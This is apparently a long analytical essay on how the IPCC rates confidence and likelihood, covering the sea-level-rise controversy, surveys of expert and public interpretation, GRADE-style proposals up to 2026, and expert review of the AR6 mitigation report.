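Expert elicitation produces individual numbers and a clear rule for combining them, which IPCC authors do not have to provide. A weakness of the method is that a reader may not learn why an expert chose a number, which a traceable account should explain. An assessment would need the experts' reasons as well as their numbers and the rule for combining them. *Expert judgement and uncertainty quantification for climate change* (2016) goes some way towards this with a reproducible method for combining models and expert judgment, which it applies to two analyses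 of Antarctic ice loss.

### The charge of excessive caution

Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *Science* in September 2007 that the scientific consensus probably underestimated future climate impacts, especially sea-level rise (quoted at length in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*). A letter published in reply in January 2008 called several of their statements misleading. Its opening, quoted in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), disputes the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led Working Group I to understate the risk. According to Skeptical Science's summary of the defence by Solomon and others, the report had said plainly that experts could not agree on how much rapid ice loss might add. Working Group I therefore did not hide the problem, but a headline range ending at 0.59 metres may still have been a poor way to tell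 governments about it.

Hansen (2007) blamed what he called scientific reticence. A lawyer had challenged him to name a glaciologist who expected the sea to rise by more than a metre this century. He could not immediately name one, although he had sensed deep concern in private conversations and emails with relevant scientists.

Brysse and colleagues developed this into a broader theory of "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint and therefore demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. Critics can reinforce this habit. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. When the late winter was unexpectedly warm and no hole appeared, newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf. A spokesman said NASA would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

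Two ozone scientists told the researchers they saw similar caution in climate reports. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses were often more pessimistic than the figures the IPCC published. Neil Harris, who had contributed to two IPCC reports, said each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities.

Their comments are weak evidence about the 2007 decision, since the ice-sheet authors gave a different explanation. The facts also fit a simpler account, in which the authors included only what they could calculate. The main thing they left out was more likely to raise sea level than to lower it, so the result would have been too low even if nobody had been afraid of drama. Brysse and colleagues could answer that insisting on a calculation is itself a form of restraint. They describe refusing to give an estimate as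 perhaps the "ultimate version of under-prediction".

The record of past forecasts is also mixed. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, and the actual rate from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres. But its 1990 projections of warming and sea-level rise were both too high, and its temperature projections since 1995 were about right. Its 2007 claims about hurricanes were somewhat stronger than those of a later panel of ten experts. Its 2007 claim about Himalayan glaciers was far too dramatic, although that claim came from Working Group II and the theory mostly concerns Working Group I.

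In a 2019 article on Common Dreams, researchers who had written a book about scientific assessments again concluded that scientists tend to underestimate threats. They found no sign of deliberate deception, and thought the reports accurately reflected expert opinion. One cause they proposed was "univocality", scientists' sense that they need to speak with one voice. The 2010 guidance note warned groups about a different problem, overconfidence, which can make a range too narrow at either end.

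These criticisms are not fully independent, because Oppenheimer co-wrote the 2007 article and both interview studies, and Oreskes also worked on the interview studies. Other scientists criticised the 2007 range too, but the evidence for a general habit of understatement comes largely from one group of collaborators.

### Whether a lower standard of proof would help

*Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* (Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues, 2021) compares the standards of proof in climate science and law. American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%, while climate scientists often require 90 or 95% before making a claim. A company could therefore escape liability because a scientist declined to draw a conclusion that the court would have accepted. Lloyd and colleagues want the IPCC to use "more likely than not" routinely,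 not just as an additional term.

Their best example is a study of tropical cyclones by eleven scientists. Under the usual standard of 95%, they had low confidence that humans had affected the intensity of cyclones in any ocean basin. When they then asked what the balance of evidence supported, ten of the eleven concluded that the strongest cyclones had become detectably more intense worldwide, and eight concluded that human influence had contributed.

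Lower standards of proof increase the risk of false alarms, as Lloyd and colleagues acknowledge. They want the IPCC to keep its stricter standards, but would like authors to report what the evidence supports at several levels of proof. This seems reasonable. It is harder to accept their suggestion that "medium confidence" is roughly equivalent to "more likely than not", since the IPCC no longer treats confidence as a probability.

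Their proposal would have made little difference to how the IPCC reported on the ice sheets. Few experts in 2007 would have called a rapid collapse by 2100 more likely than not, so a prediction of collapse would have failed the lower standard too. Coastal planners need to know about a disaster that has a 5% chance, so the IPCC has to report improbable outcomes as well as probable ones, in line with the 2010 guidance note.

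### When planners relied on a low-confidence claim

In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a study in *Nature* that projected more than a metre of sea-level rise from Antarctica alone by 2100. In their model, meltwater widened cracks in the floating ice shelves until the shelves broke up. This exposed tall cliffs of ice, which collapsed under their own weight and exposed more cliffs behind them. DeConto and Pollard wanted to explain why sea level was 5 to 20 metres higher about three million years ago, when the world was up to 3°C warmer than today. Their model produced large, rapid ice loss only when it included collapsing cliffs.

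Lipscomb and colleagues describe how this result affected planning. In 2017, several US government agencies published an "Extreme" scenario of 2.5 metres of sea level rise by 2100. The number came from an earlier calculation, based on extending a curve derived partly from Bamber and Aspinall's elicitation, in which the chance of exceeding 2.45 metres was 0.1%. The agencies cited DeConto and Pollard as a reason to think the probability might be much higher. California added regional effects and told planners in 2018 to consider a rise of 3.1 metres at San Francisco for critical assets, up from 1.4 metres in 2013. The state lowered the figure to 2 metres in 2024.

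By then other researchers had challenged the original study. One group showed that cliff collapse was not needed to explain the ancient sea levels unless those levels were near the top of the uncertainty range. DeConto and colleagues revised their projection in 2021 and put Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise this century at half a metre or less. In 2024 another team tested cliff collapse in three ice-sheet models and found that the ice tended to stabilise.

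Lipscomb and colleagues conclude that planners should base construction and land purchases only on findings with medium or high confidence, but would still use low-confidence claims to test plans. Suppose engineers design a levee for 1 metre of sea-level rise, with the option of raising it to cope with 1.5. If a new study then projects 3 metres, they might make inexpensive preparations for that too, but they should not buy much more land for a wider levee. New Zealand's guidance takes roughly this approach. It uses the IPCC's medium-confidence figures for its main high-end scenario and the low-confidence ones for further tests of long-lived projects.

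California's experience is good evidence that low-confidence numbers can mislead people, but it does little to show that the IPCC was wrong to publish them as it did in 2021. The state relied on a new study and a government report that did not clearly separate the disputed processes from the rest. Lipscomb and colleagues prefer the IPCC's two sets of projections. They also write with hindsight, since planners in 2018 could not have known that the projection would come down. Behar works for San Francisco's public utilities commission, so he knows the problem firsthand, but his employer would also bear some of the cost of preparing for higher sea levels.

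### The later record

Measurements cannot settle the argument yet. Sea level is now rising by about 3.7 mm a year, which would add about 37 cm over a century, well inside the 2007 range. The range will prove too low only if the rise speeds up, as scientists expect.

Later assessments provide stronger evidence for the critics. In 2009, scientists from eight countries projected 1.4 metres of sea-level rise by 2100 in a report for the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research, according to SpaceRef. The IPCC's 2007 report had not presented the top of its range as an upper bound, but the IPCC's 2013 range under high emissions began at 0.52 metres, only 7 cm below the top of the 2007 range.

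Later research has also challenged the most dramatic projections. In 2022, Roderik van de Wal and colleagues estimated that the highest physically plausible rise by 2100 with 5°C of warming was 1.27 to 1.55 metres. They judged that the large ice shelves were unlikely to collapse this century. The ice sheets contributed 0.88 of the 1.55 metres, about half the 1.78 metres that Bamber and colleagues had reported as the 95th percentile for the same warming. The experts in the elicitation may have been too pessimistic, or van de Wal and colleagues may have dismissed the ice-cliff mechanism too soon.

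Lipscomb and colleagues see an emerging consensus that a sea-level rise of more than 1.5 metres by 2100 can be ruled out with at least medium confidence. That level of confidence may be enough for planning an ordinary road, but the owner of a nuclear plant might want more. The 1.5-metre limit is still about two and a half times the highest figure in the 2007 summary.

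## The special reports of 2018 and 2019: how authors and readers use the terms

Between October 2018 and September 2019 the IPCC published special reports on 1.5°C of global warming, on land, and on the ocean and the frozen parts of the Earth. Each brought together authors from more than one Working Group, so people with different habits had to rate findings in the same report, though they all had the 2010 guidance note. Researchers have since counted the uncertainty terms in these reports and interviewed IPCC authors about them. Others have surveyed IPCC experts and the public on what the terms mean.

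### Counting the terms

Janzwood counted how often the three reports used terms from each of the IPCC's scales: evidence and agreement, confidence, and likelihood. Confidence terms had become much more common over earlier reports, and he found that this trend continued. Mach and colleagues had already found that authors used all three scales more in the fifth assessment than in the fourth, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme. Most of Mach's team had worked for the IPCC in some role, so they were partly studying their own system.

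Anyone can repeat such a count by searching for the words, but the result is hard to interpret. If a chapter has forty findings with high confidence and its predecessor had twenty, the science may have improved. The authors may also have started to label findings they used to state without a label, or dropped weaker findings, as the 2010 note encourages.

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, favour the last kind of explanation. They write that high confidence ratings have become more common since the first assessment in 1990, and link this to a suggestion that authors use confidence terms only when evidence is robust and agreement is high. That suggestion dates from 2011, so it can explain only the later part of the rise.

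*Uncertainty* suggests that authors add confidence terms partly because they expect governments to ask for them. When governments approved the Working Group I summary in 2021, Saudi Arabia repeatedly objected to wording outside the calibrated language. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary of one exchange, the Saudi delegate argued that "dominant" was not a calibrated term and that "more than 50%" meant "likely" rather than "very likely". If the Bulletin's account is accurate, the delegate confused a share with a probability, because the IPCC authors were using "main driver" for a cause responsible for more than half of a change. Even as a probability, "more than 50%" would be "more likely than not".

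Germany's delegate, by contrast, asked why the authors called it "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean, when they could have stated this as a fact. The authors replied that natural variability could hide the difference in the near term or at low levels of warming. The term was useful here because the question about it led the authors to explain what doubt remained.

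The political explanation would be fairly easy to test. Governments approve only the summaries line by line, so if governments are driving the increase, use of the terms should have grown faster in the summaries than in the chapters.

The growth of calibrated language may also put research that is difficult to rate at a disadvantage, such as an anthropologist's account of how one community copes with drought. Authors are supposed to rate their key findings, and *Uncertainty* warns that such work is therefore less likely to produce one. Readers would then see a summary of rated statements without knowing what was left out because it was too difficult to rate.

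### Authors disagree about what confidence is

Janzwood also interviewed IPCC authors and found persistent confusion about how the scales differ. In Kause and colleagues' summary of the interviews, some authors treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a separate "meta judgment" about the quality of a likelihood estimate.

Suppose a chapter contains the sentence "Summer rainfall in the region will *likely* decrease (*medium confidence*)." An author with the second view would mean that the probability of a decrease is at least 66%, and that the basis for this estimate is only moderately good. An author with the first view would find the sentence odd, because it appears to rate the same thing twice with different results, and might delete one of the terms without much caring which.

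The first view contradicts the 2010 guidance, under which confidence is not a probability. The second is closer to the guidance, and Helgeson and colleagues recommended it to keep the IPCC's findings consistent. But the guidance describes confidence as a judgment about the validity of a finding, and a finding need not contain a likelihood. Authors who think of confidence only as a comment on probabilities would not know how to interpret a statement such as "adaptation is often underfunded (*high confidence*)".

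Researchers had reported this confusion as early as 2005, and it persisted after the co-chairs decided in 2010 to remove the odds from confidence levels. The authors Janzwood interviewed wanted clearer guidance, and he recommended that the IPCC provide it.

A traceable account could partly solve this problem, since authors who explain how they reached "medium confidence" will usually reveal what they took the term to mean. Readers who have only the summary cannot tell what the authors meant by it.

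### A survey of IPCC experts

Interviews can show that a view exists but not how common it is, so Kause and colleagues surveyed experts working on the sixth assessment and its special reports. They emailed land report authors in April and May 2018 and the other experts in October. 346 people opened the survey, but many skipped questions, and 47% did not give their discipline. The table shows how well respondents in the main disciplines said they knew the guidance on confidence and how often they said they followed it.

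| Discipline | Number who answered | "Familiar" or "very familiar" with the guidance | Follow it "very frequently" or "always" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 16 | 87% | 81% |
| Earth sciences | 45 | 73% | 69% |
| Life sciences | 29 | 66% | 52% |
| Social sciences | 49–52 | 64% | 53% |
| Engineering | 26–28 | 64% | 50% |

The physical scientists' 81% stands out, but it represents only 13 of 16 people. About half of the life scientists, social scientists and engineers did not say they follow the guidance very frequently, which is the more striking result. The true share may be higher, because people who know the guidance well were probably more willing to answer a survey about it, and some respondents may have exaggerated how often they follow it.

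Unfamiliarity with the guidance explains at most part of the difference. Among life scientists, 66% knew the guidance but only 52% followed it regularly, and experts in all disciplines gave it similar ratings for clarity and usefulness. The guidance may suit some kinds of evidence better than others, in which case training would not help much.

Kause and colleagues then gave the experts pairs of ratings, such as robust evidence with medium agreement, and asked what confidence level they would assign. They used seven of the nine possible pairs, leaving out two that appear less often in IPCC reports. The experts could also decline to assign confidence.

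As the guidance intends, the experts assigned higher confidence when evidence or agreement was higher. They gave evidence more weight than agreement, although the 2010 note does not tell authors to do so. Agreement also mattered more when the evidence was robust. This makes sense because agreement among scientists who have little evidence may only show that they share an assumption.

The effect of evidence on confidence differed slightly between disciplines. One step up in evidence, for example from medium to robust, raised the engineers' confidence by 0.14 of a level more than the earth scientists', so going from the bottom of the evidence scale to the top would widen the gap by just over a quarter of a level. The life scientists differed from the earth scientists by a similar amount, but that result could be due to chance. Discipline therefore seems to affect whether experts use the guidance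 more than it affects the confidence level they choose when given ratings for evidence and agreement.

That last condition matters because, in a real chapter, the authors must first decide whether the evidence is medium or robust. The survey supplied that rating, so it tested the easiest part of the job. Two teams could agree on what to do with "medium evidence" and still disagree about whether their evidence was medium.

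The experts also went beyond the note's instructions. The note has no rule for cases where evidence and agreement are both medium, yet only 4% declined to give a confidence level for them. When evidence was robust but agreement low, 14% declined. This combination is hard to interpret, since one would expect robust evidence to produce agreement.

### The same word with a different range

In the last part of the survey, the experts translated terms into percentages. Kause and colleagues combined "likely" and "very unlikely" with high and medium confidence, which gave four combinations. Each expert saw every combination both alone and in a sentence from an IPCC report, and gave the lowest and highest probability it might represent. In one sentence, a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation this century was "very unlikely" (*high confidence*).

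Under the IPCC's rules, "very unlikely" means 0 to 10% at every confidence level. The experts' answers only partly matched the rules. They gave wider ranges when confidence was medium than when it was high, and wider ranges for terms in a sentence than for terms alone.

The first result shows that experts mix the confidence and likelihood scales even when they interpret a finished statement. This is a mistake under the guidance, but an expert who reads "likely" with medium confidence has good reason to allow for a probability below 66%. This resembles the trade-off between precision and confidence in Helgeson and colleagues' model.

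The effect of context is a bigger problem for the IPCC, because its terms always appear in context. The experts had opinions about ocean circulation but not about the phrase "very unlikely" on its own, and those opinions may have affected their answers. Defining the terms in advance was supposed to prevent this.

The scale is not easy to remember, either. Kause and colleagues describe "exceptionally unlikely" as 0 to 10%, which is the range for "very unlikely", instead of 0 to 1%. This is probably a typo, but a reader without the table would not notice it.

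### How the public reads the likelihood terms

Most people who read an IPCC finding have never seen the guidance note. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) studied how readers interpret likelihood terms, with 25 groups in 24 countries and 17 languages. The participants read sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probability they thought each sentence conveyed.

On average, readers gave the terms probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They took "very likely" to mean a probability below 90% and "very unlikely" to mean one above 10%. The pattern was much the same in every language, so better translation would not remove it.

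Readers who underestimate "very likely" will worry too little about a flood that the IPCC expects, while those who overestimate "very unlikely" will worry too much about a remote disaster, or will suspect scientists of exaggerating when it does not happen.

Kause and colleagues cite research finding that people disagree more about the meaning of positive terms such as "likely" than negative ones such as "unlikely", and that they tend to interpret a term in line with what they already believed about the subject. Someone who thinks climate scientists are alarmist can read "likely" as a 50% chance and find nothing in the sentence to correct that reading.

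To test a remedy, Budescu and colleagues showed some participants the numerical range beside the word, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)". These participants gave answers closer to the IPCC's definitions and distinguished better between adjacent terms. The IPCC defines its terms in a footnote or box near the start of a summary, which people who read only a quoted sentence may not see. Printing the range each time would make the sentences clumsier, but journalists' quotations would then include the numbers, and the change would need no new research or revision of the scale.

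Printing numbers beside the terms works only for likelihood, because confidence levels have had no numbers since 2010. Beside a term like "medium confidence", the IPCC could instead print the ratings for evidence and agreement, so that readers would at least know what the term is based on.

### Checking for traceable accounts

To find out whether chapters contain the accounts that the guidance requires, an auditor would have to trace a sample of key findings back to the sections that support them, because neither a count of terms nor a survey of experts can show this. The auditor would record whether the authors describe the evidence and the agreement there, and whether they explain how they got from those ratings to a confidence level. The second question takes more judgment than the first, which is almost clerical, so two people should answer it independently and compare results.

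In *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, Miersch and Minx looked at existing systematic reviews of research on how to limit climate change, and at how the latest IPCC report had represented them. They concluded that the assessment of evidence on climate solutions often falls well short of the standards in the health sciences, which leads to unclear justifications. Theirs was a narrative review, without strict rules for selecting and scoring cases, so it supports the claim that the problem exists but doesn't show how often it occurs.

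An audit would also be useful to the IPCC. *Uncertainty* points out that traceable accounts are partly meant to help the scientists who defend a summary in front of governments. When a delegate challenges an author on "high confidence", the author can turn to the relevant section, provided it contains an explanation.

### The GRADE system

In 2017, Mach and colleagues proposed making likelihood the preferred way to report a finding. This would suit the experts in the survey, who already let their doubts about the evidence affect the probability, as IPCC authors did for sea level in 2013. But Helgeson and colleagues' objection still applies, because a reader could not tell from the likelihood how good the evidence was.

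A different group of researchers would keep the confidence scale and change how authors arrive at a rating. Their model is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations), a system that medical organisations use to rate the certainty of evidence. In outline it has six steps:

1. Reviewers define a narrow question. It names the patients, the treatment, the alternative to the treatment, and the outcomes that matter.
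2. They search the literature systematically, select studies by rules fixed in advance, extract the results and judge the quality of each study.
3. For each outcome, they choose a starting level. Randomised trials traditionally start at "high" and observational studies at "low".
4. They lower the rating by one or two levels for each serious problem that they find under five headings.
5. They may raise the rating of observational studies, for example if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.
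6. They publish the final rating, which is high, moderate, low or very low, in a table with a reason for every change.

Skea and colleagues list the five headings in step 4 and call GRADE complementary to the IPCC's guidance. The table compares the headings with what authors should consider under the 2010 note.

| GRADE heading | The problem | Closest part of the IPCC's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in the studies may have distorted the results | Quality of evidence |
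| Inconsistency | The studies give different results | Consistency of evidence |
| Indirectness | The studies concern different people, places or measures from those in the question | None by name |
| Imprecision | The combined result has too wide a range | None in the evidence rating; authors may express it as a likelihood or a range |
| Publication bias | Studies with unwelcome or dull results may never have appeared | None by name |

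Some of what the IPCC assesses also has no clear counterpart in GRADE. GRADE rates consistency among results, but not agreement among scientists. It also has no obvious place for theory, which the IPCC counts as a type of evidence. Physicists knew that carbon dioxide traps heat long before anyone could detect the warming, but that knowledge would have counted for little in a system built around trials.

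GRADE's main advantage is in steps 3 to 6. Reviewers must start from an initial rating and explain each change to it, whereas the 2010 note lets authors assign a confidence level without explaining how they derived it from their ratings. A reader who disagrees with a GRADE result can therefore find the step that produced it. Reviewers must still judge matters such as whether an inconsistency is serious, but they make these smaller judgments separately and give a reason for each.

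### An invented example from climate policy

Suppose reviewers ask whether a carbon tax reduces emissions from power stations within five years, and they find nine studies. Nobody randomly assigned countries to have the tax, so all nine are observational and the evidence starts at "low" certainty. Seven studies found a fall in emissions and two found no effect. The reviewers cannot explain the difference, so they lower the rating one level for inconsistency. The effect is too small to justify raising it, so the final rating is "very low".

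An IPCC team might look at the same nine studies and call the evidence medium and the agreement high. It could then report, with medium or even high confidence, that carbon taxes reduce these emissions. Both groups would have followed their own rules, but a minister who read both conclusions would be confused.

The difference comes largely from the starting level. More recent GRADE guidance lets reviewers start observational studies at "high" if the reviewers use a strict method to check for bias. The nine studies might then lose one level for bias and one for inconsistency, and end at "low". Governments rarely assign policies at random, so the choice of starting level would affect nearly all evidence on climate policy. The IPCC would have to make this choice before it could use a version of GRADE. If it kept the medical convention of starting observational studies at "low", most findings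 about policy would get low ratings, and the scale would hardly separate good evidence from bad.

The system would also take a lot of work. A systematic review can take a team a year or more, and a chapter may have dozens of key findings. IPCC authors are volunteers and could not produce the reviews themselves, so other researchers would need to publish them before the assessment began.

In *Recommendations for producing knowledge syntheses to inform climate change assessments*, Ford, Biesbroek and colleagues think author teams should mainly assess existing syntheses, because in many fields they can no longer read the individual studies. They calculate that the peer-reviewed literature on climate change grew by 14.7% a year from 1990 to 2023, doubling about every five years. But they write that the climate field has too few syntheses, and that universities often treat producing them as second-class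 research outside medicine.

Physical scientists have a partial substitute for something like GRADE, because modelling groups around the world run the same experiments and pool the results. This gives IPCC authors a large body of comparable evidence. Skea and colleagues note that no similar method is widely used to synthesise empirical climate research. The need for something like GRADE is therefore greatest in Working Groups II and III, and fewer experts there seem to follow the present guidance.

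A systematic review suits a narrow question, such as Ford and colleagues' example of whether access to green space reduces deaths in heatwaves. IPCC findings are often broader, such as a statement about what limits adaptation in poor countries. To reach such a finding, authors would have to combine several reviews on different questions and weigh one line of evidence against another, as they do now. GRADE would document the judgments within each review but leave this final step unchanged.

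### The 2026 proposal

Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, limit their proposal to quantitative studies of policies that governments have already implemented, as used in the reports of Working Groups II and III, because it has the best chance of working there. IPCC authors would base their confidence ratings on systematic reviews, which would give the ratings a clear and traceable rationale. Where no such review exists, Miersch and colleagues offer intermediate steps that would still improve the rating.

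Michael Mastrandrea, who led the writing of the 2010 guidance note, is one of the co-authors. He and his co-authors now write that the framework is hard to apply, and that confidence statements often rest on "expert judgment rather than a transparent and replicable process". That is a considerable concession, but it draws the contrast between judgment and transparency a little too sharply. Traceable accounts were meant to make expert judgment transparent, and GRADE reviewers also exercise judgment. The proposal would be better described as a way to make authors show their judgment at more points.

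Several teams could test the new framework's claim to be replicable by rating the same set of policy studies, with half the teams using the framework and half using the 2010 note alone. If the teams using the framework agreed with one another more often, that would justify the extra work it requires. Miersch and Minx tested and refined an earlier version of this approach with IPCC authors and stakeholders. Such testing can establish that people find a framework usable, which is easier than showing that it makes their ratings more alike.

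### The Reading workshop and the Bureau

The proposal appeared three weeks before the IPCC's workshop on methods of assessment at the University of Reading, from 10 to 12 February 2026. Skea and colleagues wrote in their briefing that one aim of the workshop was to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen the IPCC's practices, "including uncertainty assessments". They drew attention to both GRADE and the proposal.

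The workshop also dealt with artificial intelligence, and Skea and colleagues insisted that AI systems cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings. They cite research in which general-purpose language models were overconfident and specialised ones failed to capture the reasoning behind the IPCC's ratings. They present this as a permanent limit, but the research cannot establish that, because by their own account the technology gains new capabilities every month. Elsewhere in the briefing, they list "confidence calibration" among the possible uses of small language models. A better reason for people to assign the ratings is that somebody has to answer for them when a reviewer or a government questions them.

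For the special report on cities, each chapter team must declare its use of AI on a form, and the Technical Support Unit checks the text. The IPCC has no such form for the reasoning behind a confidence level, although it evidently can require documentation when it is concerned enough about a problem.

According to the University of Reading's *IPCC Workshops Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems and Methods of Assessment Impact report*, the methods workshop and a companion workshop on knowledge systems produced recommendations for the IPCC. The IPCC (2026) published the companion workshop's report in June. The IPCC's Bureau recorded that participants in the methods workshop strongly agreed that the IPCC needed some kind of standing body to write and update guidance on AI.

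The Bureau met in Geneva two weeks after the workshop, on 26 and 27 February, to advise on a review of the IPCC's principles and procedures. Edvin Aldrian, a vice-chair of Working Group I who had helped to plan the workshop, said that chapters applied the uncertainty guidelines inconsistently. He also mentioned gaps in quality control and differences in capacity between countries. According to the IPCC paper on the meeting, these points "fell outside the scope of the cluster topics". The Bureau forwarded twelve other topics to the Panel, including copyright and the IPCC's carbon footprint, but did not forward Aldrian's points.

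This was partly an accident of how the Bureau had arranged its agenda, and nothing in the paper suggests that anyone thought Aldrian was wrong. A related idea did go forward. Şiir Kılkış, another Bureau member, suggested that review editors help find expert reviewers, especially for topics with low confidence or low agreement. That would bring more outside scrutiny to the ratings that need it most, but it would not make ratings comparable across chapters.

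The Panel then put off the whole review, deciding at its March 2026 session in Bangkok to consider the principles and procedures at future sessions, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok* (2026). New uncertainty guidance might not have to wait for that, since the 2010 note was never part of the formal procedures. But Working Group I sent its first full draft to outside experts in August 2026, so its authors would have to go back over findings they have already written if they adopted a new method now.

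## The sixth-cycle mitigation report: expert review and review editors

Expert review gives people outside the IPCC's author teams their first chance to challenge a confidence rating. Working Group III's 2022 mitigation report drew about 22,000 comments from experts on its first draft and about 32,000 more from experts and governments on its second, by Skea and colleagues' count. Edwards (2022), in *Peer Review*, puts the report's total at 59,212. The other 5,000 or so probably came from governments in a last round on the summary. The IPCC has published the comments with the authors' replies, so a reader can follow an objection to the final text, although this often takes some work.

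### From registration to reply

Would-be reviewers register on the IPCC's website and describe their own expertise, including any publications. The IPCC accepts them "unless they fail to demonstrate any relevant qualification", according to a rule that Edwards quotes. Palutikof, Boulter and colleagues (2022) analysed the reviews of the fourth and fifth assessments in *Enhancing the review process in global environmental assessments*, the fullest study of the process. They knew of nobody the IPCC had turned away because of their publication record. Registration may close before the review does, so latecomers can still miss out. For a different report, the UK government's notice *IPCC Methodology Report on Inventories for Short-lived Climate Forcers* (2026) gave experts until 13 February to register for a review that ended on 27 February.

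The IPCC's *Review* gives the dates of the mitigation report's three review rounds. Experts reviewed the first draft from 13 January to 8 March 2020, and experts and governments reviewed the second from 18 January to 14 March 2021, eight weeks each time. The first round covered the 17 chapters and the annexes, and the second also covered the Summary for Policymakers and a longer Technical Summary. In the third round, from 29 November 2021 to 30 January 2022, governments could see the final chapters but commented only on the Summary for Policymakers. Outside experts therefore had no formal opportunity to object if the authors changed a confidence rating in a chapter after March 2021.

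Reviewers identify the page and line each comment concerns. The Technical Support Unit compiles the comments in spreadsheets and sends them to the author teams with the reviewers' names attached. The authors write a reply beside each comment. According to Edwards, they usually reject a comment because it is outside the report's scope or because no published, peer-reviewed research supports it. Unlike a referee for a scientific journal, who can recommend rejecting a whole paper, an IPCC reviewer can only recommend changes.

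### Following comments to the final text

The report sorts future emissions scenarios into categories by how much warming they lead to. Andreas Fischlin, a Swiss scientist who was then a vice-chair of Working Group II, commented on the first draft. The IPCC's *AR6 WGIII First Order Draft Review Comments and Responses* records the reply that the authors had fine-tuned the category labels and that warming likelihoods had been "added to the labels as part of the approval process". This was an improvement because the approved summary describes one category as limiting warming to 2°C "(>67%)", so readers can see that even these scenarios leave up to a one-in-three chance of exceeding 2°C.

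But the reply starts with "Noted" instead of "Accepted" and credits the change to the approval process, so readers cannot tell whether Fischlin's comment made any difference. He had to comment by March 2020, and governments did not meet to approve the summary until March 2022, so somebody wrote or finished the reply at least two years after the comment. Edwards, a lead author of the Working Group I report, recalls that its Technical Support Unit went back over both review rounds late in the process and made chapter teams answer comments they had missed or put off. Something similar may have happened here. A reply written that late can explain the final wording, but it is poor evidence of how the authors weighed the objection when they received it.

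Carl Schleussner of the research organisation Climate Analytics objected to the use of "net zero", the point at which emissions and removals balance, in the chapter on long-term pathways. He called its dates for when regions and sectors would reach net zero "outright dangerous to present to policy makers". He asked the authors to separate emission cuts from removals when writing about anything smaller than the whole world, and suggested a box on net zero in the summary. The reply in the IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Second Order Draft Review Comments and Responses* was that the text had been "substantially revised in response to reviewer comments". To find out which of his requests the authors followed, a reader has to compare two drafts of a long chapter.

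Edwards's account helps explain such vague replies. It takes about four months to format and distribute a draft, wait eight weeks for comments and compile them. The authors keep rewriting in the meantime, so by the time they see an objection, the sentence it refers to may have moved, changed or disappeared. They then have to move between the comments, the draft that reviewers saw and their current draft.

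The same objection can also get different answers from different teams. Rauli Partanen, a Finnish reviewer, told two chapter teams that "renewable energy" was a poor term because it includes some polluting sources and excludes nuclear power. He wanted "low carbon" instead. The Chapter 12 team accepted this, replying in the IPCC's file for that chapter that it had already replaced the term where relevant in one section and would look at the others. The Chapter 17 team kept "renewable energy" and replied that it was using the term in a specific discussion of what could replace coal, oil and gas. Both teams may have been right, since a term can suit one discussion and not another. Either reply is more useful than the one Schleussner received, because it tells the reader what the team did or why it left the text alone.

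Some replies are unusually frank. When the French government complained that Chapter 13 neglected small companies, the authors conceded that they had "not done justice" to them and mentioned the limited literature. A European Commission official found a section of Chapter 16 confusing and proposed a different structure. The authors replied that they had considered this but left the section alone because other people had praised it, which is arguably a weak reason.

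Other comments got almost no response. Michael Grubb, a coordinating lead author of Chapter 1, urged his colleagues to reconsider how the Technical Summary balanced the benefits and drawbacks of climate policies. The whole reply in the IPCC's file is "noted". Grubb could presumably raise the matter with them in person, but then the published record would omit that discussion.

The authors did not have to defend a confidence level in any of these cases. The closest thing to a dispute over certainty comes from another report of the same cycle, the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming. Many of its reviewers were uneasy about BECCS, a technology in which power stations burn plants and bury the resulting carbon dioxide. They objected that the authors presented it as viable on a very large scale. Edwards, citing Hansson and colleagues' study of the review, considers this presentation misleading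 and says it remained in the final report. One of the authors' defences was that the IPCC must not be "policy prescriptive", meaning it must not tell governments what to do.

This defence does not answer the objection. Whether BECCS can work on a large scale is a question about evidence, which an author can answer without recommending anything. Edwards admits that he sometimes gave the same kind of reply while working on the Working Group I report. The rules require authors to explain each rejected comment, but an explanation that misses the point can still formally satisfy them, so someone other than the author has to notice the problem.

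### What review editors can and cannot do

The IPCC gave that job to review editors in 1999. Three years earlier, critics had accused the IPCC of corrupting peer review by changing a chapter after the final meeting on the 1995 report. According to Edwards, the accusation was false because the participating governments had agreed to the changes. But the dispute showed that the IPCC lacked clear rules for closing a review.

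The Working Group's Bureau chooses review editors in the same way and at the same time as authors. Each chapter has two or three, so a report of 17 chapters needs between 34 and 51. A vice-chair of the Working Group may serve as one. Review editors help the Bureau find expert reviewers, oversee how authors handle comments and disputes, and ensure that the text adequately reflects genuine controversies. At the end they submit a written report. They cannot rewrite or block a chapter, and the authors remain responsible for the text. Their tasks also don't include checking that a confidence level follows from the evidence. If a reviewer argues that a finding deserves "medium" instead of "high confidence", and the authors consider the argument and disagree, the comment has received proper consideration. The review editor then has grounds to press further only if specialists are divided and the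 text doesn't reflect that.

Review editors also have very little time. Reviewers submitted 54,000 comments in the first two rounds, or about 3,200 per chapter if spread evenly over the 17 chapters. Edwards says that one of the review editors for his chapter was exceptionally diligent and the other two less so. He does not blame them much, since they had to check thousands of comments on a highly technical, 100,000-word chapter while doing their ordinary jobs. This is one author's impression of one chapter in a different Working Group, but the number of comments suggests that editors elsewhere had the same problem.

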